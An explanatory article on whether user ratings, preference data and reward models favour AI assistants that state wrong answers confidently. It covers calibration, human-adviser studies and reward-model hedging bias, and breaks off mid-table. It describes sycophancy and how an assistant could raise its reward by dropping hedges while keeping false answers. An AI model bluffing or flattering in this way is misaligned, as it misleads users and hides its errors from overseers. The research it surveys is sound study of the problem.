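# Do engagement and preference metrics reward confident errors in AI assistants?

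## What is a confident error, and how are AI assistants rated?

A confident error is a false answer stated without any sign of doubt. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of writing. The assistants give many right answers, but they often give false ones in the same tone. Their developers decide what to train and release partly by asking people which answers they like, and partly by tracking how much people use the product. People who ask a question usually don't know the answer, so these measures might favour an assistant that sounds sure over one that admits it doesn't know.

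### Five replies to one question

Suppose a user asks in what year the American meteorologist Glenn Brier published his rule for scoring weather forecasts. The year was 1950. An assistant could reply in five ways:

- Right and confident: "1950."
- Right and hedged: "I think it was 1950, but I'm not certain."
- Abstention: "I don't know."
- Wrong and hedged: "I think it was 1957, but I'm not certain."
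- Wrong and confident: "1957."

A confident error is a wrong answer given without a hedge, even if it has no word like "certainly" or "definitely". A bare "1957" counts if it is wrong, because nothing in it would prompt the user to check. Errors are usually unhedged; *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of the models' wrong answers.

The list follows the order in the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version ranks the confident right answer first and the confident wrong answer last (OpenAI, 2025). The confident wrong answer belongs last because, although both wrong replies give the same false year, the other one gives the user a reason to look it up. Such warnings can make users less likely to accept wrong answers. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers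 attached hedges to exactly those turns on which the AI partner was wrong, and users' acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. The effect depended on where the hedges appeared. When they were based on the AI's own measured uncertainty, 13 of 42 were attached to correct turns, and acceptance did not change significantly.

The middle of the ranking is less settled and varies across OpenAI's worked examples. On a hard competition maths problem, OpenAI gives the same grade ("minor issues") to an assistant that admits failure after real attempts and to one that offers a flawed solution while flagging its doubts. The grades differ for an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text. If the assistant has not memorised the hash, saying "I'm not sure" and pointing to the right tool is fine, but a hedged guess is a violation. This is probably because a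 flawed solution may still contain useful steps, while a wrong hash is useless.

The most debatable comparison is between a hedged right answer and a plain one. OpenAI counts a needless "if I remember correctly" before a correct hash as a minor issue. The hedge is clutter to someone who already knows the answer is right, but it is a fault only where the assistant had good grounds to be sure. Suppose the assistant gets only 60 of every 100 questions like this one right. If it answered them all plainly, it would give 60 confident right answers and 40 confident errors. A user who knew those odds would want the hedge on all 100, including the 60 correct ones.

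### Calibration and how to score it

Calibration is the match between an assistant's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. When a well-calibrated assistant states 90% confidence, it is right about nine times in ten.

Calibration applies to words as well as numbers. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) sorted models' answers by the confidence phrases in them. For Qwen, one of the two models compared, answers with "I am confident" or "certainly" were right 79.9% of the time, those with "I believe" or "likely" 41.7%, and those with "not sure" or "possibly" 28.3%. But about two thirds of Qwen's answers had no such phrase, and only 58.7% of those were right. *Wrong with Confidence* found a weaker signal in unprompted hedges. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The wording scored 0.56 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance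 and 1 is perfect separation.

For numerical confidence, the usual summary is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\right|$$

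If an assistant gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.2. If it gives another 100 at 50% confidence and 50 are right, the gap is 0. Averaging the gaps over all 200 answers gives an expected calibration error of 0.1.

Expected calibration error has known defects. Models tend to state the same few confidence values, such as 95 and 100, so the result depends on where the bin edges fall. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports differences of up to about 13% for GPT-5.2 between 10 bins and 20. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a defect that matters more here, which is that a system that always states high confidence can get a deceptively good score where accuracy is high. An assistant that gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and claims 97% confidence every time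 has an expected calibration error of 0.02, but its stated confidence doesn't show which five answers are wrong.

The Brier score avoids bins. For each answer it takes the stated probability $p$, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. Lower is better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence costs $0.9^2 = 0.81$. A wrong answer at 50% costs 0.25. A right answer costs 0.01 at 90% and 0.25 at 50%. An assistant that is right half the time therefore pays 0.41 on average if it claims 90%, and 0.25 if it admits to 50%. In general, if the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected cost is

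$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule: nobody can improve their expected result by stating a confidence they do not have.

This was the purpose from the start. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau would end up "playing the system", issuing whatever forecast scored best instead of the one they believed. (His original version adds up the squares for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, double the modern figures.)

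ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, applied the score to 15 models, using 200 four-choice questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. Random guessing with an honest 25% confidence earns 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but that contrast is between these two, whose scores are the same to three decimals. The models that fell below the guessing baseline despite reasonable accuracy make the stronger case that accuracy and calibration come apart.

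All 15 models were instructed to state a percentage. That rarely happens in ordinary use, and OpenAI tells its models to express doubt in conversational language rather than figures unless someone asks for figures. So an assistant may produce good probabilities on request and still answer "1957" in a chat without expressing any doubt.

### Hallucination and sycophancy

Writers often conflate confident errors with hallucinations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives two within a few paragraphs, one that requires a confident tone and one that covers any "plausible but false statements". *Epistemic Traps* (2026) uses the narrow sense, the high-confidence assertion of falsehoods, which is the same as a confident error. The broad sense is more useful here because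 it separates content from tone. Under it, "I think it was 1957, but I'm not certain" is a hallucination if the year is wrong, but it is not a confident error because the assistant expresses doubt.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) count it only where the user has signalled a false belief and the assistant endorses it, which excludes errors that come only from gaps in knowledge. The taxonomy in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), by contrast, lists excessive praise as a type of hallucination.

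Confident errors and sycophancy can overlap. If a user writes "Brier published it in 1957, right?" and the assistant replies "Yes, in 1957", the reply is false, confident and sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues mention mathematical proofs as an area where deference to the user leads to confident wrong answers. But when OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of its own researchers, the chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong. Nobody had suggested a date, so the chatbot had nothing to agree with. Sycophancy can also occur without any false statement. OpenAI's Model Spec gives an example of a violation in which the assistant praises a user's haiku without mentioning that it breaks the 5-7-5 syllable pattern. Evidence that people reward flattery therefore does not by itself show that they reward bluffing.

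### Who does the rating

Five kinds of measurement feed into decisions about assistants, and they differ in how much the judge can know.

| Measure | Who judges | When | Can the judge know whether the answer is true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | Paid raters, some of them experts | Mostly before release, with two answers side by side | Sometimes, given expertise or time to look it up |
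| Thumbs up or down | The user who asked | Right after reading, if at all | Seldom; most users ask because they do not know |
| Public votes | Visitors to a voting site | Right after reading two anonymous answers | Only if they chose a question they can check |
| A/B tests | Nobody rates truth directly; the company compares groups of users | Over the course of a trial | Depends on what the company counts |
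| Retention | Users, by coming back or staying away | Days or weeks later | Perhaps by then, though people return for many reasons |

Paid raters follow instructions. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it would use the Spec as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" working on human-feedback training. The Spec's default behaviours already included expressing uncertainty. Guidelines can tell raters to rank a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one, but raters can only do so if they notice the error. A quick search can settle whether a date is 1950 or 1957, while a long legal analysis may take hours to check. Specialists can help with this checking. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that expert reviewers preferred the model o3-pro to its sibling o3 in every category tested and rated it higher for accuracy, though that rating is the reviewers' opinion rather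 than a count of right answers.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the user who asked the question, the person least able to judge the answer. A user who gives "1957" a thumbs-up is rating how the answer reads. The ratings are still of some use. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing an overly flattering update in April 2025, notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the ratings don't capture errors that the user never notices. Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena ask visitors to compare answers and hide the models' names until they have voted. This removes brand loyalty but doesn't help visitors who don't know which answer is correct.

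An A/B test gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. It misses whatever the company's measures miss. The measures OpenAI lists are thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These work well for qualities that users notice, such as speed, but less well for errors they may never notice, such as a wrong year. In January 2026, OpenAI cut one model's default thinking time because, according to its release notes, it had observed that users prefer faster responses.

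Retention, the share of users who come back after a set time, can at least reflect an error, but only if the user discovers it. For example, someone who repeats "1957" in a lecture and gets corrected may stop using the assistant.

### From choices to training

Pairwise choices matter most for training because companies can turn them into a score. They do so with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how much people will like an answer. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of one answer $y$ beating another answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

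$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices that raters made. If raters pick the plain version of an answer over the hedged version 60% of the time, the best-fitting lead is about 0.41 points. The formula has no term for truth, which affects the scores only as far as raters recognised it and let it influence their choices.

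The assistant's own training then runs in stages. OpenAI describes starting with a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and fine-tuning it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely. In the usual formulation, which Shapira and colleagues set out, a penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it started. Besides how much people are predicted to like a response, OpenAI names correctness, safety and adherence to the Model Spec as signals, so the assistant won't necessarily learn to sound confident even if raters preferred it.

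Whether a given measure has that taste is something one can test. With the content held fixed, does it score a confident wrong answer above a hedged one, or above an abstention? Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, supply a clean format for reward models. They compare "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", keeping the question and X identical. Writing C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, they argue that a reward model competent at the task should satisfy

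$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I).$$

A metric rewards confident errors if an incorrect answer scores higher on its own, $r(I)$, than with an expression of uncertainty added, $r(I{+}U)$. For thumbs or votes, $r$ is replaced by the share of ratings that are favourable. An abstention makes no claim, so a comparison between an incorrect answer and an abstention can only keep the question the same.

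Hedges add words, so length can distort a comparison between hedged and plain answers. Developers sometimes penalise long answers to curb padding, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this penalty removes hedging in particular. A fair test therefore compares answers of equal length, for instance by adding neutral words to the plain version.

The test also has to include right answers. A metric that favours unhedged wording only when the answer is correct is consistent with OpenAI's ranking. If it gives the same bonus to "1950" and "1957", it rewards tone alone, and an assistant trained on it would score higher by dropping its hedges everywhere.

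## Do people prefer confident answers even when they are wrong?

In most experiments on this question, people judged a confident adviser better than an equally accurate but more cautious one, unless they could easily see the adviser's mistakes. But "prefer" can mean that a user likes a reply, believes it, or acts on it. For example, a user who reads "I think it was 1957, but I'm not certain" may act on the reply by putting 1957 in a lecture. If the date is wrong, the hedge ought to make the user believe it less and be less likely to act on it, but the user may still like the reply because of the warning. Thumbs ratings and pairwise choices record liking, so hedging hurts an assistant's ratings only if people like its replies less for it.

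### Human advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), a Wake Forest University press release on what appear to be the same experiments, adds that the two advisers were right about the same number of stocks out of 24, yet two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

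The students preferred the overconfident adviser, but the calibrated one would have the better Brier score. Suppose both called 18 of the 24 stocks correctly, one always at 75% confidence and the other always at 95%. The calibrated adviser would score 0.19 and the overconfident one 0.23, where lower is better. The students seem to have misjudged the advisers' competence. They thought the overconfident adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they also thought that adviser had got more stocks right. Both beliefs were related to their preference. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

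Competition for clients strengthens the incentive to sound sure. In experiments by Radzevick and Moore (2011), *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, overconfidence helped advisers sell their advice, both when they competed with other sellers and when each had a single customer. Competition made the advisers more overconfident, even when they differed in quality. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a repost of a press report on what appears to be the same research, describes one experiment in which volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not which weight the adviser had picked, which favored confident advisers. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and buyers were willing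 to forgive a poor record.

Confidence can also reduce a speaker's credibility when the speaker turns out to be wrong. Tenney and colleagues (2007, 2008) gave participants hypothetical eyewitness testimony in which some witnesses made errors. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) recounts that an error greatly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less damage to a hesitant witness's. Tenney and colleagues' explanation is that people presume an informant is well calibrated until they see evidence against it.

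Sah and colleagues suspected that comparing confidence with accuracy had been harder for the students in the stock experiments than for the participants who judged witnesses. In their first study, 184 people estimated the weights of ten strangers from photographs, received advice, and could then revise their estimates. Each person had one of four fictional advisers, whose stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30% and who was either always right or always wrong about the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each of those five. Confidence helped accurate advisers, but confident, inaccurate ones received low credibility ratings.

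In the second study, feedback on the adviser's accuracy was either unavailable or costly. Confident advisers were then more influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying data on an adviser's performance when the adviser was more confident. Similarly, an AI assistant's confident error may discourage users from checking the answer and finding the mistake.

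People don't necessarily dislike advice that contains uncertainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons reported 11 studies in which participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice. Participants rated advisers who said they were "not sure" lower than confident ones. But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range or a probability, or for calling one outcome "more likely" than another. An adviser can confidently state a 70% chance. When participants had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. The result may not fully apply to factual questions. Nobody can be certain about a future event, but the year of Brier's paper is on record, and a user may take "70% likely" as a sign that the assistant should have looked it up.

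Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain. Advisers also looked more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, even if it was lower on average. This should favour an assistant that hedges only when it has reason to.

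### What readers believe about an assistant's answers

A language model's internal probabilities often give some indication of which of its answers are likely to be wrong, but people reading the answers mostly can't tell. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both the models' confidence and how well 301 participants in the United States could judge the answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers measured each model's confidence using its internal probabilities, which users don't normally see.

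The models' and participants' confidence can be compared by how often a randomly drawn right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants who read the ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. These models are old, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews more recent results and gives a range of 0.70 to 0.85 for models on realistic factual questions.

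Participants also overestimated how often the models answered the exam questions correctly. The size of that overestimate may differ in everyday use, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set and PaLM 2 on 50%, so anyone used to a more reliable assistant would have guessed too high. The choice of questions does not as easily explain why participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, because a mix of easy and hard questions should, if anything, have made that easier.

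In a further experiment, the researchers had the model say that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and give a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants believed answers less when the model expressed more doubt, as they should. But they also believed answers more when the explanations were longer, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on that task with long explanations of a hundred words and 0.57 with none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

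Hedges did help when they matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues looked at the subset of existing ratings in which the wording happened to match that confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a re-analysis, not a new experiment. Hedging this way also depends on an internal signal that is far from perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* gives the example of a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but has to discard over half of its right answers. An assistant that hedged often enough to cover most of its errors would likewise hedge many right answers, and any penalty users attach to doubt would apply to those too.

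### Raters who miss errors

Steyvers and colleagues measured belief but did not ask people which answers they liked. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied ratings closer to those that companies use in training. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, for ten types of error, and another group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though the first group had noticed them.

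The refusal result suggests that an assistant might do better with raters by making something up than by declining to answer. But it is only indirect evidence of how raters judge "I don't know", because refusing to write a product description isn't the same as admitting to not knowing a fact.

The researchers then varied the tone, using hidden instructions to make the models respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality, marked errors and judged how assertive each text was, and the researchers checked a subset for errors themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter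 and made fewer claims. A reward model trained on these ratings would wrongly score the cautious texts as less accurate than the ordinary ones.

Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but this does not show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since people may also perceive a good answer as more assertive, as Hosking and colleagues point out. The effect of the hidden instructions is better evidence of cause. The assertive instruction raised quality ratings slightly, while the cautious instruction produced the worst-rated texts. But in the cautious instruction, the researchers told the model to sound defensive and unfamiliar with the topic, not just to hedge, and the refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%. They left refusals out of their main analysis, but the remaining texts still differed from an otherwise normal answer that admits uncertainty once.

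### Hedges and what users do

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured liking, belief and action in the same experiment. Their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources. Most also saw a fictional AI system's answers, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. The system was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some participants, half of its answers, chosen at random, began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems", also at random.

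| What participants saw | Confidence in the system's answers (1–5) | Final answers that matched the system's | Correct final answers | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 3.95 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 3.66 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 3.80 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | – | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

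When the system used first-person hedges, participants believed it less, agreed with it less and got more answers right, but they also wanted to use it less. One participant called the system "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it". A company that chose between these two versions based on how much people wanted to use them would pick the one without hedges, even though its users' accuracy was about nine percentage points lower. However, participants only reported in a questionnaire how much they wanted to use the system, and people may not behave accordingly.

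Participants' general opinion of the system barely changed. They rated its trustworthiness, which covered qualities such as ability and integrity, at 3.90 without hedges and 3.86 with first-person hedges. Impersonal hedges did not make participants any less willing to use the system, but their effects on belief, agreement and accuracy were too small to be statistically significant. No wording in this experiment clearly improved accuracy without lowering approval somewhat.

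In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from people relying less on the system's wrong answers. When the system was wrong and never hedged, only 33.0% of participants' final answers were correct, compared with 64.7% among people who saw no AI answers. In the first-person group, the figure was 52.0% when the wrong answer came with a hedge and 43.6% when it didn't. Since 43.6% is still well above 33.0%, the hedges seem to have made people warier of the system as a whole. This wariness helped because the system was wrong half the time. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, it would help less and could lead users to reject more right answers.

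Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) isolated the effect of an AI's wording on whether people rely on it in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with only the opening words of an AI reply, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. When the opening was strongly confident, they relied on the reply 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. Reliance can differ much more between individual phrases. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on replies that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time and on those that began "I am certain it's" 96% of the time.

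Rathi and colleagues combined reliance with how often models are wrong when they sound sure:

$$\text{over-reliance risk} = P(\text{user relies} \mid \text{confident wording}) \times P(\text{answer is wrong} \mid \text{confident wording})$$

For GPT-4o, the estimate is about 7.5% in English (66.3% × 11.3%) and about 11.7% in Japanese (78.9% × 14.9%). Both figures are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from trivia.

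GPT-4o used far more hedges in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply when it was in Japanese. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so listeners learn less from a hedge. An assistant that hedged every answer might similarly teach its users to ignore hedges.

### What decides the result

Whether people prefer confident wrong answers depends a lot on whether they can check them and whether they do. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave users of a conversational search tool a way to check facts. Some always checked and others never did, and reliance on the chatbot persisted. A warm manner also made users more likely to agree with its wrong answers. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a similar finding from Penn State University, where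 users trusted a chattier chatbot more even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Warmth and chattiness are different from confidence, so a test that changes all of them at once can't show which one people responded to.

It also matters when people find out whether an answer was right. Someone who taps thumbs-up straight after reading "1957", or who votes on a public leaderboard without knowing the answer, is in the same position as participants in Sah and colleagues' second study, who got no feedback on accuracy unless they made an effort to get it. A backlash like the one confident witnesses suffered can only show up in later measures, such as retention.

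How a system words its doubt affects what people blame for it. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why they thought the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of those who had seen first-person hedges pointed to the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who had seen impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. This fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people penalised advisers for saying "not sure" but not for giving a probability. Doubt seems to hurt an adviser most when it sounds like a personal shortcoming. Stating a medium level of uncertainty may even help, since it increased trust in a 2025 experiment by Xu, Song and Lee, cited by Rathi and colleagues.

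Researchers know least about the effect of stakes. Buyers in the weight-guessing market still preferred confident advisers when small sums of money were at stake. Kim and colleagues chose medical questions because errors there can be serious, but their participants received a flat $5 and were not asking about their own health. The researchers warn that people may behave differently when they look up their own symptoms. With higher stakes, users might check answers more, or they might want reassurance and resent hedging.

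The experiments mostly show that people penalize doubt or fail to notice errors, and seldom that they like certainty for its own sake. Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain answers ("1957") even more than on emphatically confident ones ("I'm certain it was 1957"). In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, sounding authoritative helped little, and sounding unsure had a larger, negative effect. The students who preferred the overconfident financial adviser come closest to showing a liking for certainty, but they also believed that this adviser knew more.

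Either the penalty for hedging or the failure to notice the error could be enough to make a bare "1957" outscore a hedged answer, and the two need different remedies. Giving raters the correct answer would help them catch the false date, but it might not stop them from marking down "I think it was 1950, but I'm not certain", even if the assistant had good reason to be unsure.

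## Do the models that score answers during training penalise doubt?

Usually they do, judging by the open reward models that researchers have tested. These models tend to give an answer a lower score if it contains a hedge, whether the answer is right or wrong. One likely reason is that raters dislike doubt. But training an assistant on these scores doesn't guarantee that it will sound more confident, and in one direct test the assistant didn't.

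### From raters' choices to reward scores

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a set of human choices published by Anthropic, the maker of Claude. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a regression used those comparisons to predict which response the raters had chosen:

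$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$ than B, −1 if it has less and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature shifted the probability by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful responses. One feature was how "authoritative and assertive" a response was, but its definition also covered a lack of nuance, so its weight doesn't isolate the effect of hedging.

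*Relying on the Unreliable* searched for words of doubt and certainty in four sets of compared texts used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. When compared directly, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. The raters were biased against doubt, but not in favour of emphatic certainty. Hedged texts may also have lost for other reasons, since a writer who hedges may know less about the subject.

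The reward model's scores followed the same order, with much larger gaps. For questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the plain version's lead of 5.89 points over the hedged one means that it would win 99.7% of the time. A lead that matched the raters' choices would be about 0.2 points at most. But the replies the model scored contained only opening words, such as "I think it's", and named no city, while the raters had compared whole texts. The size of the gap may therefore partly reflect how the model handles fragments.

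The low score for emphatic openings doesn't match how much people rely on them. In the same paper, participants relied on answers with plain openings 86% of the time and on those with emphatic openings 89% of the time.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of the same response and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to one and "Confidence: 2" to the other, after a prompt that explained the scale. The copies differed only in the number, so any difference in score must have come from it. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the original dataset marked the response as the worse of a pair. When the researchers gave the worse response a high number and the better one a low number, the worse response won far more often than it had without the numbers. Ordinary preference data rarely contain such numbers, however,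 so the result does not show how reward models treat a hedge in normal prose.

### The same answer with and without a hedge

Fein and colleagues tested doubt expressed in normal prose by adding "I'm not entirely sure" to otherwise identical answers and scoring them with five reward models. Three came from the Skywork family, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which then led the RewardBench2 leaderboard. One came from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the fifth was the older OpenAssistant model, known as DeBERTa after the language model it is built on.

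The roughly 27,000 test items came from four question sets: school mathematics (GSM8K-MC), academic subjects (MMLU), factual questions with tempting wrong options (PlausibleQA) and a mixture of reasoning tasks (BigBench). The middle columns below show the share of questions on which a wrong answer scored higher with the hedge than without it. A reward model that met Fein and colleagues' standard would be above 50% everywhere.

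| Reward model | Maths | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Loss of accuracy when the right answer is hedged (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% | 27.1 |

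Overall, all five models scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and dataset was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA. The newer models favoured the plain wrong answer more strongly than DeBERTa did, so better general performance had not removed the bias.

The last column concerns accuracy, meaning how often the right answer outscores a wrong one. When the right answer had a hedge and the wrong one didn't, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. DeBERTa's accuracy fell least, but it was already low, since the model did no better than chance in a separate test on school maths. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the top model on the leaderboard, a hedged right answer outscored a plain wrong one on only 26.5% of the maths questions and 46.3% of the MMLU questions.

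### When a penalty for hedging is reasonable

A reward model can penalise hedging on a right answer and still be consistent with Fein and colleagues' ranking, as long as it scores that answer above a wrong one. *Wrong with Confidence* found that hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones, so a reward model that can't check a date might score "I think it was 1957" below "1957". This would be a sensible way to guess which of two different answers is right, but it is harmful as a training signal because the assistant can raise its score by dropping the hedge and keeping the wrong date.

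That defence also requires the penalty to depend on how the reward model itself rates the answer. Fein and colleagues checked this by separating the questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest from those on which it scored a wrong one higher. In the second group, the model was in effect treating the right answer as a mistake, so it should have scored a hedged version of it higher than a plain one. Skywork-Llama-8B's penalty for hedging barely depended on whether it could identify the right answer. It scored the plain version of that answer higher on 99.7% of the MMLU questions it got right and 98.6% of those it got wrong.

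### Removing the hedging direction

Inside a reward model, each reply becomes a long list of numbers called activations, and the last step usually turns this list into a score by a weighted sum. Fein and colleagues looked for the pattern in the activations that marks a hedge, and then removed it. They fed the model hundreds of questions with the same answer in both wordings and recorded the activations at the end of each reply. Subtracting the average for the plain replies from the average for the hedged ones gives a direction, which they scaled to length one. If $p$ is that direction and $h$ the activations for any new reply, the repair replaces $h$ with

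$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The term $p \cdot h$ measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction. The subtraction sets that amount to zero and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged.

A short calculation shows why this works. If the score is $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant, the reward gap between hedged and plain replies is

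$$w \cdot (\bar{h}_{\text{hedged}} - \bar{h}_{\text{plain}}),$$

where the bars mark averages. The difference in brackets lies entirely along $p$, so the projection removes it, and the average gap on the examples used to find $p$ becomes zero. The method needs no retraining and no new human ratings. Whether it works on other questions is something only a test can settle.

In the test, the repair nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy when a right answer was hedged. The table also shows how often on MMLU each model scored a plain right answer above its hedged version, before and after the repair.

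| Reward model | Loss of accuracy, before → after (points) | Plain version scored higher, when the model had the question right | Plain version scored higher, when it had the question wrong |
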